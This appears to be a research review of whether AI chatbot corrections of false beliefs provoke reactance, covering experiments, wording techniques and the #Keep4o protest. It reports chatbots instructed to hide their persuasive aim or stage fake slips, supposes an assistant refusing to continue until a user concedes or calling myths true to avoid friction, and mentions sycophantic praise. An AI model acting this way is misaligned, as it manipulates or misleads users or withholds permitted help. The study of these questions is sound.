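Müller and Holzinger attribute backfire to a mismatch between the source and people's outlook. If so, backfire should be most common among students who distrust institutions, but these students had the lowest rate after the standard fact-checks, at 16.7%. The three groups included only five such students in total, so this is hardly evidence against the theory. The study didn't measure anger or threats to freedom.

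### How to test for reactance

To show that reactance made a correction backfire, a study would need to establish four things:

1. People felt that the correction threatened their freedom, as measured by a questionnaire.
2. It made people angry and led them to argue against it, if only in their heads.
3. People ended up believing the false claim more than a randomly assigned control group that received no correction.
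4. The threat led to the anger and counter-arguments, and these led to the stronger belief. This is called mediation.

The best way to do this is again to keep the facts the same and vary the pressure. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) tests whether language models show human biases, and its version of Dillard and Shen's procedure would suit people too. One message recommends a change ("consider doing it responsibly") and the other demands it ("you have to stop it"). For our user, both messages would give the same explanation about tall buildings, but only one would order her to stop believing the myth.

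To tell whether a correction backfires, researchers would also need a group that gets no correction. Suppose average belief in the lightning myth ends up at 78 without a correction, 45 after a mild one and 55 after a forceful one. The forceful wording made the correction 10 points less effective, which may well be reactance. But a backfire would mean belief above 78, and the forceful correction still left belief 23 points below that.

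Mediation analysis estimates how much of that 10-point difference anger explains. If the forceful version raises anger by 2 points on a seven-point scale, and each point of anger goes with 5 points more belief, anger accounts for 2 × 5 = 10 points, the whole difference. The 5-point figure is less reliable because researchers can randomly assign the wording but not the anger, and people who were surest of the myth may have got angriest. Researchers should therefore adjust for people's initial beliefs and measure anger before asking for the final rating.

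The studies so far meet only some of these conditions.

| Study | Threat to freedom | Anger and counter-arguments | Belief compared with a control group | Mediation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, 2024 | No | No | Yes, and belief fell | No |
| Costello and colleagues, 2026 | No | No | Yes, in the second experiment, and belief fell | No |
| Wardle and colleagues | No | In transcripts only | No | No |
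| Wise and colleagues | No | In transcripts only | Preferences only, with no clear boomerang | No |
| Müller and Holzinger | No | No | Yes, with no significant difference | No |
| Zhao, 2017 | Yes | Yes | Mostly opinions, with a boomerang in some groups | Yes, but not from threat to boomerang |

Zhao's experiment on the legal ages for drinking and marriage comes closest to testing whether reactance explains resistance to a chatbot's correction, but it used written messages instead of a chatbot. In that experiment, poor arguments explained the boomerang effect better than threats to freedom did. The chatbot experiment about burgers measured threat and anger but not false beliefs.

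A chatbot experiment could meet all four conditions without much extra work. Researchers could repeat *Just the Facts* with a control group, a version in which the chatbot tells people what they must believe, and a short questionnaire about pressure and anger. They would need larger groups than the first experiment, which had about 130 people in most versions.

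## Does a correction from a machine threaten freedom less than one from a person?

A correction from a machine probably doesn't threaten freedom less than one from a person, and it may threaten it slightly more. Several experiments have given people a chatbot's arguments while varying whether they believed they were talking to an AI or a human. Those who believed it was an AI accepted the arguments about as readily as the others, or somewhat less readily. Most research on reactance concerns messages from people, but these experiments give designers little reason to hope that machines avoid the problem.

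### Reasons to expect a difference

Suppose our user's brother-in-law corrects her about lightning over a family dinner. If she gives in, he has won in front of everyone at the table, and he may bring it up again later. An assistant gives her none of these reasons to resist, because it isn't her rival and there is no audience. It will also answer her tenth objection as patiently as her first, and she can end the conversation whenever she likes.

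Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, expected corrections from AI to meet less resistance than corrections from people. People respond less socially to machines than to other people, so they should feel less pressure and argue back less. They should also worry less about losing face, which in politeness theory covers both the wish for approval and the wish to make one's own choices. Many people also assume that machines are neutral, a mental shortcut called the machine heuristic.

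But a machine could also provoke more reactance. Our user knows her brother-in-law and can guess his motives, but the assistant is run by a company with its own interests, and she can't see what instructions the company has given it. She may also resent being told what to think by a tool. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) quotes a ChatGPT user who complained that a new model was "even daring to make demands". And some people may feel that a machine has no standing to judge them. A parent nervous about vaccines might accept a correction from a doctor with children of her own, but bristle at the same words from a chatbot.

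Some of these arguments are not about freedom. Someone who fears embarrassment may resist a correction even if she feels entirely free to disagree with it.

### Changing the label

One way to test these arguments is to have a language model do all the correcting but tell some people it is a human. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, did this with 955 people. Of these, 506 named a conspiracy theory they believed, and 449 named some other belief that most experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. GPT-4o argued against the belief in a two-round conversation. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to an "expert", and also varied whether the model wrote in a neutral or a more human-like style.

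Belief fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs. Neither the label nor the style made a significant difference. In their comments afterwards, 45% of the expert group clearly described a human, 21% correctly suspected an AI, and the rest didn't write enough to tell. Leaving out those who suspected an AI didn't change the result.

Boissin and colleagues conclude that the chatbot's evidence persuaded people, and that a human with the same facts and calm manner should do equally well. *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) quotes Boissin as cautioning that the source of a correction could still matter in other settings. Boissin's team planned to test an AI that people had reason to see as hostile or untrustworthy.

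The experiment is less informative about reactance, because the researchers report no measure of anger or threat to freedom. An expert also differs from an AI in ways other than being human. If people found the expert pushier but also more credible, the two effects could have cancelled out. Slightly more people abandoned the study in the expert group (47.5%, compared with 42.7%), perhaps because some felt pressured, but they could have left for many other reasons.

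*Artificial Influence?* tested the effects of seeming expert and seeming human separately. Its 1,690 American participants all held a false or unsupported belief, and ChatGPT argued with those in the treatment groups. The researchers told some of them that they were talking to ChatGPT, some that they were talking to an expert, and others that they were talking to a fellow survey respondent who disagreed with them. The supposed expert reduced people's certainty more than the supposed fellow respondent did, but ChatGPT under its own name did not do significantly better than the fellow respondent. If people resisted machines much less than humans, ChatGPT should have had an advantage over a fellow respondent with no special knowledge.

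Ballot and colleagues did measure threats to freedom. Their 554 participants, from the United States and Britain, each believed a conspiracy theory about COVID-19. Some debated it with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, knowing it was an AI. Others debated it with the same model but thought it was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. To make this believable, the researchers added delays and occasional spelling mistakes, and ran the experiment only during office hours. A control group chatted with the model about the fire department.

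| Group | Average change in belief | Ended below the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Debate with an AI | −7.1 | 12% |
| Debate with a supposed human | −12.9 | 18% |
| Unrelated chat | +0.8 | Under 1% |

People found the AI more threatening to their freedom and self-image than the supposed human, though both differences were small, at about a quarter of a standard deviation. They also saw the AI as less neutral, by about half a standard deviation. The researchers had predicted that the AI label would work better.

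Perceived threat to freedom explains little of the 5.9-point gap in belief. The human label lowered perceived threat by 0.47 points on a seven-point scale, and each point of threat was associated with 1.60 points more belief after the debate. This accounts for about 0.47 × 1.60 = 0.75 points of the gap, and the contribution wasn't statistically significant. Perceived neutrality accounts for about 3.9 points. However, people gave these ratings after the debate, so some may have called the AI biased because it hadn't convinced them.

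The measured gap between the human and AI labels may be too large. Ballot and colleagues removed 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, about a third of the human-label group. They had no reason to remove similar people from the AI group. The people they removed had started with beliefs similar to the others', but may have been harder to persuade and quicker to feel manipulated. Removing them could have made the human label look more persuasive and less threatening than it was.

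Ballot and colleagues suggest that their result differs from Boissin's because health matters more to people personally, or because people have become warier of chatbots. Neither experiment tested these explanations.

Some evidence suggests that people may be more open to persuasion when they think it comes from a machine. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* reports an experiment in which people debated either a human or GPT-4 and then guessed which it had been. Those who thought they had debated an AI moved further towards their opponent's view. But the researchers didn't control what people believed about their opponent, and someone who found an opponent unusually convincing may have concluded for that reason that it was a machine.

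### Robots, faces and voices

Other researchers have varied how human a machine seems, with conflicting results. In an experiment on dietary advice described by Cox and colleagues, Ghazali and colleagues found that commands provoked more reactance when they came as text than when they came from a robot with non-verbal cues. But Roubroeks and colleagues, who tested advice on saving energy when using a washing machine, found that people who saw a picture or a short film of a robot beside the advice felt more reactance than people who read only the text.

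The topic of the advice probably isn't the whole explanation, because Ghazali and colleagues found the reverse in another experiment. In *The influence of social cues in persuasive social robots* (2018), a robot that moved its head, changed its expression and varied its tone of voice provoked more reactance than one that only spoke and blinked. The effect was stronger among people who felt involved in the task.

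A human-like manner could plausibly have both effects, since a friendly face may soften an order but can also make it seem to come from somebody who wants something. These experiments used advice about behaviour, and most assistants have no face. Boissin's finding that a human-like writing style made no difference is a better guide to how text assistants should write, although it concerns belief, not reactance.

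### Suspicion about who is behind the chatbot

What people think a chatbot is trying to do seems to matter more than whether they know it is an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no label, and another saw a prominent notice that the content was AI-generated. A third group saw the same notice and the chatbot's instructions, which named the position it would argue for and told it to hide that it was trying to persuade people.

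Opinions moved towards the chatbot's position by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 points with the AI notice. People probably learned nothing new from the notice, since at least 98% of each group knew they had talked to an AI. Among people who saw the instructions, opinions moved by only 6.3 points.

These people found the conversation more manipulative and argued against it more. But their anger did not rise significantly and stayed near the bottom of the scale in every group. Without the anger, this looks more like wariness than full reactance. On average, opinions still moved in the chatbot's direction, so there was no overall boomerang effect.

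In *Just the Facts*, by contrast, telling people that an AI would try to change their minds made little difference. The results may differ because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants learned that the chatbot was supposed to conceal its aim, or because they were discussing policies instead of facts. The two researchers can't say which part of the disclosure put people off. Still, the contrast suggests that an assistant can be open about disagreeing with a user without losing much of its influence.

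Warnings about political bias also make people resist corrections. For *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic misconception, such as the belief that trade deficits shrink a country's wealth. Before receiving a correction from GPT-4.1, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the party they opposed, and saw a photo of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with one of that party's politicians.

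Without the warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The warning cut that drop by 28%, to 0.86 points. Warned participants also wrote and argued more. DiGiuseppe and Robison think this fits motivated reasoning driven by party loyalty, though ordinary caution about a biased source might explain some of it.

*Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action* connects AI more directly with threats to freedom, though it used images instead of corrections. Images labeled as AI raised perceived threat by 0.60, compared with 0.33 for images that viewers took for photographs. Greater perceived threat was associated with more reactance, and more reactance with less willingness to make sacrifices for the climate. But people may feel tricked by an artificial picture of a disaster and not by an argument from what they know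 is a chatbot.

### Users who didn't ask for a correction

Like the earlier debunking experiments, these studies relied on volunteers. Boissin and colleagues recruited 8,274 people, but only 1,997 finished, and the researchers then excluded about half of those. Ballot and colleagues recruited people with negative views of COVID vaccines, who are fairly hard to persuade, but included only those who had used chatbots before, which left out people who refuse to use AI.

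Everyday corrections are often unsolicited. Suppose our user asks an assistant to design a school poster with five facts about storms, one of them the lightning myth. If the assistant corrects the myth, she might feel that it has overstepped, particularly if it refuses to continue until she accepts the point. But she might also be grateful, because the correction saves her from printing a mistake and she has much less invested in the myth than a conspiracy theorist has in a theory.

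DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment comes a little closer to this situation. Participants answered survey questions about the economy without offering any belief for discussion, and the researchers chose one of their misconceptions for the chatbot to correct. Agreement with the misconception still fell substantially, but some of the fall may be regression to the mean, because the experiment had no comparison group without a conversation. The participants had still agreed to be in a study, and they weren't trying to get anything else done.

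A better test would give people a writing task that contains a myth and randomly assign them either an assistant that corrects it or one that completes the task without comment. Researchers would have to track people who leave. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required at least two rounds of conversation, and they note that in real life people could ignore the chatbot or leave sooner.

Some users may also mind unrequested corrections more than others. *Label, Debunk, or Nudge?* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared AI that labelled or debunked health misinformation with AI that only nudged people. The nudges worked better among people with a greater need for control, apparently because nudges made them feel more autonomous. The study had only 123 participants, so it is at most a hint that such people prefer an assistant that lets them judge for themselves.

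### Corrections in public

A private chat has no audience, but many chatbot corrections now happen in public. On the social network X, anyone who doubts a post can reply "@grok is this true?", and the chatbot Grok usually answers beneath it within seconds. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites a count of more than 1.5 million such requests in English to Grok and another AI assistant, Perplexity, between February and September 2025.

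The person who tags Grok has asked for a correction, but the person who wrote the post hasn't. For the poster, most of the supposed advantages of being corrected by a machine disappear, because other people can see the exchange and a human opponent started it. Most requests seem to reflect real doubt, but some users tag Grok to mock the poster. A poster who gets angry when mocked this way may be reacting to the mockery rather than to Grok.

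The audience may not be large. *Asking Grok* (2026), which analysed 169,137 exchanges with Grok, describes its use as widespread but shallow, and *Fact-check?* notes that the answers often reach few people. But even a few onlookers could make it embarrassing to back down.

An author may also have good reasons to dispute the verdict. *Fact-check?* reports that, on 188 posts, Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time. The fact-checkers agreed with one another only 59.3% of the time, so many of these posts were evidently hard to judge. Someone who keeps defending a post like that isn't necessarily showing reactance. Counts of requests and replies also don't show whether authors believed their claims more strongly afterwards.

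### Months of use

Most of these experiments measured reactions to a single conversation. A person who uses the same assistant every day for a year could get used to its corrections, or could grow increasingly tired of them, as the idea of a reactive spiral suggests.

She may also use the assistant less. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, people who had read the warnings were less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again. The warning caused this, not the correction, but the result shows that a conversation can change someone's belief and still leave them less open to the next one.

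People who use a chatbot for a long time can also come to see it as more like a friend than a tool. Some of the ChatGPT users in Lai's study had given the model a name and relied on it for comfort. A correction from it might cause them some of the embarrassment or hurt that one from a person would. It might also be easier to accept, as a correction from a friend often is. The label experiments can't show how such users would react, because their participants had only just encountered the chatbot.

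### When users really do lose an option

A correction leaves people able to believe what they believed before. Reactance theory and commodity theory apply more directly when assistants or their makers take something away from people.

| What happens | What the user loses | What becomes scarcer |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant tells her that the lightning myth is false | Nothing, though she may feel pressure to drop the belief | Nothing |
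| The assistant refuses to write a leaflet promoting the myth | Its help with the leaflet | The leaflet, unless she can easily get it elsewhere |
| The company withdraws the model she uses | Access to that model | The model |

If a user is furious after asking about a vaccine myth, it matters whether the assistant disagreed with her or refused to help, because anger at a refusal is poor evidence that corrections provoke reactance. An assistant can also do both in one reply, by calling a claim false and declining to discuss it further, which would make it hard to tell which part angered her.

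Withdrawing a model is the clearest case. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to GPT-4o. Thousands of people protested, many under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option. Lai analysed 1,482 English-language posts on X that used the hashtag.

About 13% of the posts described relying on GPT-4o for work or other practical purposes, and about 27% described an emotional attachment to it. Others objected to losing the choice itself. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one user wrote. These events follow Brehm's sequence closely. Users had been free to choose a model, the company removed that freedom, and users tried directly to get it back.

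Lai also tested whether people who described the change as coercive were more likely to demand rights, such as choice, consent or a say in the company's decisions. Of the 31 posts with words like "forced" or "imposed", 51.6% included such demands, compared with about 15% of the other posts. Coercive language was not associated with more grief or talk of friendship. Lai calls this pattern consistent with "a reactance-like mechanism".

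The evidence for that mechanism is suggestive at best. Thirty-one posts is a small number, and all 1,482 came from 381 accounts. Both measures come from the wording of the same posts, and people who complain that a company forced something on them will tend to talk about their rights. Lai didn't survey the users about anger or threats to freedom.

Commodity theory predicts that people would value GPT-4o more once they could no longer have it. Some posts did call the model unique or irreplaceable. But many of these users already depended on it or felt close to it, which would explain their distress even if scarcity had no effect. To test the theory, researchers would need to know how much the same people valued GPT-4o before OpenAI withdrew it.

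## Which wordings lower reactance?

The best-supported advice for lowering reactance through wording is to use suggestions instead of commands, but a plain correction of fact contains no commands. Reactance theory offers several other techniques. Researchers have tested nearly all of them on what people do or intend to do, such as recycling or getting vaccinated, and seldom on whether people believe something false.

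| Technique | How an assistant might use it with our user | What researchers have mostly tested it on |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting instead of commanding | "You could look up how often tall buildings get hit." | Health behaviour and attitudes towards it |
| Closing reminder of freedom | "What you put on the poster is up to you." | Intentions and attitudes, for example on recycling |
| "But you are free" request | "Could you check this before printing? But you are free to refuse." | Whether people comply with a request |
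| Politeness | "I can see why people say that, but have you considered the Empire State Building?" | Requests and plans |
| Giving reasons | "Lightning favours tall objects, so it hits some of them again and again." | Ratings of the speaker and attitudes to vaccines |
| Affirming or asking first | "Would you like to hear what happens to tall buildings?" | Attitudes to vaccines and willingness to have them |

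### Suggestions instead of commands

A command implies that someone else has already decided, while a suggestion leaves the decision to the reader. Researchers usually test whether this matters by writing a forceful and a mild version of the same message. In the studies that Ma and colleagues pooled, according to PsyPost, the forceful versions used phrases such as "must" and "have to", absolute claims, exclamation marks, or statements that the reader had no choice. The mild versions used words like "could" and "consider".

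People found the forceful versions more threatening. But messages with more of these features didn't provoke a stronger reaction than messages with fewer, and most experiments combined several features, so it is hard to tell which wordings cause the reaction. Absolute claims are the feature most relevant to factual corrections. An assistant that writes "There is absolutely no doubt about this!" isn't giving an order, but it may still seem to rule out further discussion.

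*Message effects on psychological reactance* reports a modest average correlation of 0.20 between forceful language and reactance. With groups of equal size, this is a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. If we picked one reader of a forceful version and one reader of a less forceful version at random, the first would show more reactance about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the wording made no difference.

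It is less clear that forceful language makes messages fail. In a 143-person experiment reported in *Reactance, Restoration, and Cognitive Structure*, a forceful message left readers with less favorable attitudes and intentions toward recycling than a control group. In another recycling experiment, with 134 people, a forceful message made readers angrier but didn't leave them significantly less willing to recycle than people who had read no message. That control group had only 13 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a backfire effect.

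Bernard's *Examining the Use of Alternative Restoration Scripts on the Psychological Reactance Process* found that forceful messages about exercise and nutrition provoked more anger and negative thoughts among 396 participants than mild ones did, but also produced more positive attitudes. So a wording that provokes more reactance can still be more persuasive. The forceful messages may have been clearer or made the advice seem more important.

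Rudeness, which is different from giving a command, may matter less than one would expect. *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism* describes experiments in which people read an invented social media argument about vaccination. Whether the person defending vaccines was hostile or neutral made very little difference. The argument is closer to a factual correction than the recycling messages are, but the experiments still measured attitudes and intentions. The participants were also onlookers, and people may mind hostility more when it is aimed at them.

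Adding a joke to a command doesn't seem to prevent reactance. In *Two Sides of the Same Quip*, threatening language increased reactance with or without humour, and that reactance pushed attitudes in the wrong direction. People who found the joke funny felt less reactance, but the joke otherwise tended to increase it. An assistant can't know in advance which users will find a joke funny.

### Reminding people that they are free

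Another technique is the restoration postscript, a statement at the end of a message telling readers that the choice is theirs. If the message restores their freedom, readers shouldn't need to reassert it by rejecting the advice. *Investigating the Effects of Threatening Language, Message Framing, and Reactance* suggests that in a country where everyone is an organ donor unless they opt out, a campaign could remind people that they still have a choice.

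Miller, Lane and colleagues (2007), in *Psychological Reactance and Promotional Health Messages*, had already studied such reminders alongside controlling language. The recycling experiment with 134 people is a fairly clear test. A postscript made people more willing to recycle than a filler text did when it followed a forceful message, but made no difference after a mild one. The theory predicts this, because the mild message had taken away little freedom. A plain correction without pressure may therefore gain nothing from a postscript.

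An experiment with 394 people tested messages on exercise and nutrition. The reminder reduced reactance about equally whether it came before or after the message, and the benefit was still there a week later.

People high in trait reactance may need a different approach. *Freedom-prompting reactance mitigation strategies function differently across levels of trait reactance* tested a safe-sex message on 230 people, some of whom first read a forewarning meant to prepare them for a threat to their freedom. Among people high in trait reactance, only the forewarning reduced the perceived threat, and lower perceived threat was associated with stronger intentions to have safe sex. An assistant might forewarn users by saying "This may sound a bit blunt", but the experiment did not test factual corrections.

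The "but you are free" technique applies the same idea to requests. For example, someone asks a stranger for change for the bus and adds, "But you are free to accept or refuse." *The One (Really Easy) Persuasion Technique Everyone Should Know*, a psychology blog post, recommends the technique based on Christopher Carpenter's 2013 review of 42 studies with over 22,000 people, in which it doubled the chance that people would say yes.

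A later meta-analysis gives good reason to doubt this. In *The Effectiveness of the “But-you-are-free” technique*, Fillon, Souchet and colleagues (2023) combined 52 experiments with 19,528 people and found a medium-sized effect of 0.44 standard deviations across all of them. But in the only seven studies they rated as having a low risk of bias, the effect was 0.11, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.40. The better studies are therefore compatible with no effect, and their interval excludes the overall average of 0.44.

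Fillon and colleagues also estimated that experiments like these should find a statistically significant result 6% of the time. If the technique did nothing, chance alone would produce about 5%. Many failed experiments may therefore have gone unpublished. The technique also worked better face to face than in other settings, so it may work less well when a chatbot uses it.

Even if telling people they are free to choose does work, it is poorly suited to beliefs, because people can't choose what to believe the way they can choose whether to hand over bus fare. If the assistant adds "but you are free to believe otherwise", the user may take this as sarcasm or as a sign that the evidence is weak. It would make more sense to remind her of a choice she does have, such as what to print on her school poster.

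### Polite chatbots

Politeness softens a message with hedges, questions and signs of respect, which should help the listener accept it without losing face. Cox and colleagues review several studies in which politeness had this effect. In one study of classroom requests, politeness and a feeling of closeness both reduced reactance.

Other studies in their review are less encouraging. Carpenter and Pascual found that a direct request followed by "but you are free" seemed less threatening than a polite request and got more compliance. People who exercised with a polite robot found it friendly but sometimes insincere, while an impolite robot made them work harder. Users trusted chatbots more when the chatbots wrote with high authority. These studies concern requests, exercise or trust, so they don't show how politeness affects false beliefs.

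The experiment by Cox and colleagues is the most direct test of polite wording in a chatbot that disagrees with its user. Its 158 American participants imagined that they had decided to follow a recommendation, such as eating less salt, but now intended to do the opposite. They told a chatbot running on GPT-4o their plan, and it replied with one or two sentences meant to change their minds. Each person did this twice, once in a scenario that mainly affected themselves (diet, sleep or spending) and once in a scenario that affected society (air travel, watering the garden or voting).

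The chatbot replied in one of three styles:

- The direct chatbot named the wrong behaviour and the right one, as in "You should not use a hosepipe."
- The polite chatbot made suggestions and acknowledged the person's freedom, as in "I respect your choice, but have you considered trying a lighter meal".
- The third chatbot used what the researchers call verbal leakage. It pretended to let its disapproval slip out, then corrected itself and made a milder suggestion. With our user, it might write "Ah, the old myth, um, I mean the old saying about lightning."

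The researchers expected verbal leakage to surprise people and therefore persuade them. After each conversation, participants rated statements such as "The message tried to pressure me" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). They also described in their own words how the reply had affected their plans. A researcher who didn't know which style each participant had seen sorted these answers.

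| Outcome | Direct | Polite | Verbal leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Guilt | 2.29 | 2.10 | 2.53 |
| Surprise | 2.26 | 1.87 | 2.52 |
| Attention and reflection | 3.28 | 3.39 | 3.48 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| Answers reporting no effect on plans | 52% | 27% | 40% |
| Answers reporting a change of plan | 11% | 33% | 22% |

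People found the polite chatbot less threatening and more persuasive than either of the others, and it made them less angry. The statistical tests treated the 316 responses as coming from 316 people, but each person gave two, so the results are less certain than they look. Still, the direct and polite groups differed by about 0.8 standard deviations in both threat and persuasiveness, and differences that large would probably remain significant in a test that accounted for this.

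Verbal leakage was about as threatening as the direct style but somewhat more persuasive. Some participants enjoyed it and compared the chatbot to a sarcastic friend. Others felt shamed, found it rude or doubted that such an odd chatbot could be reliable. The researchers had instructed the model to stage its slips, so a user who noticed the pretence could reasonably feel manipulated.

The polite chatbot's weakness was that it bored people. In written comments, participants called it bland, generic and monotone, and one wrote, "The response was mild and I would probably just forget about it." Some wanted it to be firmer, and a few found even the polite version patronising. However, participants' ratings of whether the message had grabbed their attention and made them stop and think didn't differ significantly between the three styles. Boredom might still matter over months of use, which a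 study lasting about eight minutes couldn't test.

### From plans to facts

These results don't transfer easily to corrections of fact, because a person can defy an order without changing any belief. When the direct chatbot told one participant to go to bed, the participant knew it was right but wrote that it "Made me want to watch TV just to spite the algorithm".

Remarks like this also can't establish a boomerang. The researchers put answers about spite in the same category as answers saying that the chatbot had made no difference, so the 52% includes both. The experiment had no comparison group that got no feedback, and the plans were imaginary. Someone who has only pretended to want a burger has little freedom to defend, so the experiment may understate how annoyed people would be in real life. But an imaginary burger is also easy to give up, so the experiment could overstate how persuasive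 the polite chatbot would be.

The direct style was also an unusually harsh comparison. The chatbot was told that it didn't need to give reasons in this style, but it could give them in the other two. A polite reply might mention that a meal was healthier or that a bus would cut emissions. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this difference and point out that participants commented mostly on style. But the reasons could still have made the polite chatbot more persuasive, and the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the softer wording.

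Even so, the direct chatbot's average scores for threat and anger were well below the scale's midpoint of 4, so people who received a bare order from it mostly didn't agree that it had threatened their freedom or made them angry. A factual correction with no order in it should usually provoke less reactance. The polite chatbot's score for persuasiveness was also below the midpoint, so "more persuasive" here means that people disagreed less strongly that it had persuaded them.

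A correction can feel like pressure even when it contains no command. *Receptive to an authoritative voice?*, a study of patronising language in nutrition advice, argues that the more strongly people sense an intention to correct them, the more threatened they are likely to feel. The topic also matters. In the chatbot experiment, people found the direct style less persuasive in the scenarios about society, and one participant objected that the chatbot "had no place in pushing me to vote or not". A correction about voting fraud could cause similar resentment, even if it is worded as plainly as one about lightning.

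### Reasons and affirmation

Giving reasons might lower reactance because it treats readers as able to judge the evidence, whereas a bare "that's false" leaves them to take the speaker's word for it. But reasons can also persuade people who feel no pressure, as the comparison with the No Facts conversation in *Just the Facts* suggests, so even if corrections work better with reasons, that doesn't prove reactance fell.

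Dawn Holford and colleagues came closest to separating the effect of giving reasons from the effect of a gentle tone, in experiments on a method called the empathetic refutational interview. In its four steps, a doctor asks about the patient's concerns, affirms whatever is reasonable in them, explains why the misconception is wrong, and then gives the facts about vaccines. The affirmation addresses what the researchers call attitude roots, the fears, loyalties or general outlook that make someone want to reject the science. In the University of Bristol's *Pioneering research reveals empathetic communication can help overcome vaccine hesitancy*, the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky says that affirming these attitudes makes people comfortable enough to consider corrective information.

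Participants, who were mostly negative or undecided about vaccination, read an exchange between a patient called Tom and a Dr Jones. Tom might argue that the authorities now recommend vaccines for every minor illness. In the fourth experiment, Dr Jones replied in one of three ways. Some participants read a bare assertion that COVID-19 vaccines are safe and effective. Others read "That's not true", followed by reasons in fairly cold language. In the affirming version, the doctor first agreed that nobody wants to overuse medicine and that diseases can seem mild, and then gave the same rebuttal more warmly. The *Supplementary Materials* to the experiments report these averages:

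| Rating of the doctor | Bare assertion | "That's not true", with reasons | Affirmation, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for the reply (1 to 7) | 3.05 | 3.19 | 3.83 |
| How compelling it was (1 to 7) | 2.72 | 3.68 | 4.13 |
| Openness to hearing more (1 to 7) | 3.79 | 3.81 | 4.16 |
| Trust in the doctor (1 to 5) | 2.56 | 2.84 | 3.03 |

Giving reasons made the reply more compelling, even when it opened with a flat contradiction. Adding affirmation to a reply with reasons significantly increased support for it, but didn't significantly change the other three ratings.

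Affirmation made even less difference to people's views on vaccination. Acceptance of vaccines rose by 0.13 points in the affirming group, 0.09 in the "That's not true" group, 0.15 in a group that read only factual information, and 0.02 in the control group. In the second experiment (1,100 participants), people found affirming replies much more compelling than bare assertions (5.18 against 3.72), but they supported Tom's own argument equally whichever reply they had read.

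These experiments are more relevant to correcting false beliefs than most research on wording, because participants rated arguments against vaccines as well as their willingness to be vaccinated. But the experiments didn't measure anger or perceived threat to freedom, and Dr Jones contradicted Tom rather than the participants. Participants who agreed with Tom may have felt contradicted too, though probably less than if Dr Jones had been talking to them.

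### Asking before correcting

Motivational interviewing, the counselling method that DebunkBot often imitated, tries to avoid reactance by leaving the decision to the patient. The doctor builds trust, finds out what matters to the patient, asks permission before offering information, and then asks what the patient makes of it. The doctor doesn't set out to refute anything. *Piloting short empathetic refutational interview modules in clinical training* explains that the newer method, the empathetic refutational interview, adds a refutation because health workers wanted training in how to deal with misinformation.

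*A field test of empathetic refutational and motivational interviewing* (Fasce, Mustață and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods in real consultations. Thirty Romanian family doctors, each trained in one method or neither, talked to 334 patients who were hesitant about vaccines against flu or HPV, a virus that can cause cancer.

Willingness to get vaccinated rose by 1.79 points with empathetic refutation and 1.26 with motivational interviewing, but only 0.43 with untrained doctors. This before-and-after comparison wasn't fair, though, because the untrained doctors' patients started out more willing, averaging 5.39 against 4.20 in the empathetic refutation group, and so had less room to rise.

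After the researchers adjusted for these differences and for similarities among patients of the same doctor, neither method had a significant effect on attitudes to vaccines. Empathetic refutation still increased willingness. Patients whose doctors used motivational interviewing were more likely than the control group to book an appointment. Bookings were also higher with empathetic refutation, but the difference was just short of significant.

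Patients were about equally satisfied with all three groups of doctors, so there was no sign that they resented having their beliefs refuted. But satisfaction is only a rough substitute for reactance, which Fasce and colleagues didn't measure directly. Many patients were also pleasantly surprised that a doctor had taken the time to talk to them, and an assistant that is always available can't easily reproduce that surprise.

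One doctor trained in motivational interviewing resolved never to contradict patients again, and to begin with "Yes, it's true" before mentioning that there was another side. An assistant that learned the same habit would tell people that a myth is true in order to avoid reactance.

Asking permission is less risky, because the assistant doesn't have to agree with anything. Cox and colleagues propose it for civic chatbots, which could ask whether someone would like an election reminder, but they didn't test it. It suits reminders better than corrections. If the assistant asks our user "May I point out a problem with one of your five facts?", she already knows it disagrees with her, and if she says no, the myth stays on the poster.

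## Does a gentler correction still correct?

A gentle correction can probably still work if it plainly states that the claim is false. Hinting at the problem often isn't enough. *Pushback in a Haystack* found that indirect disagreement did little to change most readers' beliefs. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, argue that tests of sycophancy wrongly penalise models for disagreeing courteously. These findings conflict less than they seem to, but neither paper measured how a correction that is both explicit and courteous affects belief.

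### How models disagree

*Pushback in a Haystack* took its false statements from multiple-choice exam questions, such as one on how often the number of sunspots rises. Its researchers didn't just record whether a response disagreed. They had a language model label individual phrases in the response, and checked a sample of its labels against those of two native speakers of each language. There were four kinds of phrase:

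- Explicit refutation, such as "is false" or "a correction is needed".
- Indirect pushback, which hedges, qualifies or offers an alternative, such as "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification".
- Praise for the statement, such as "excellent and insightful".
- Confirmation that the statement is at least partly right, such as "validates your finding".

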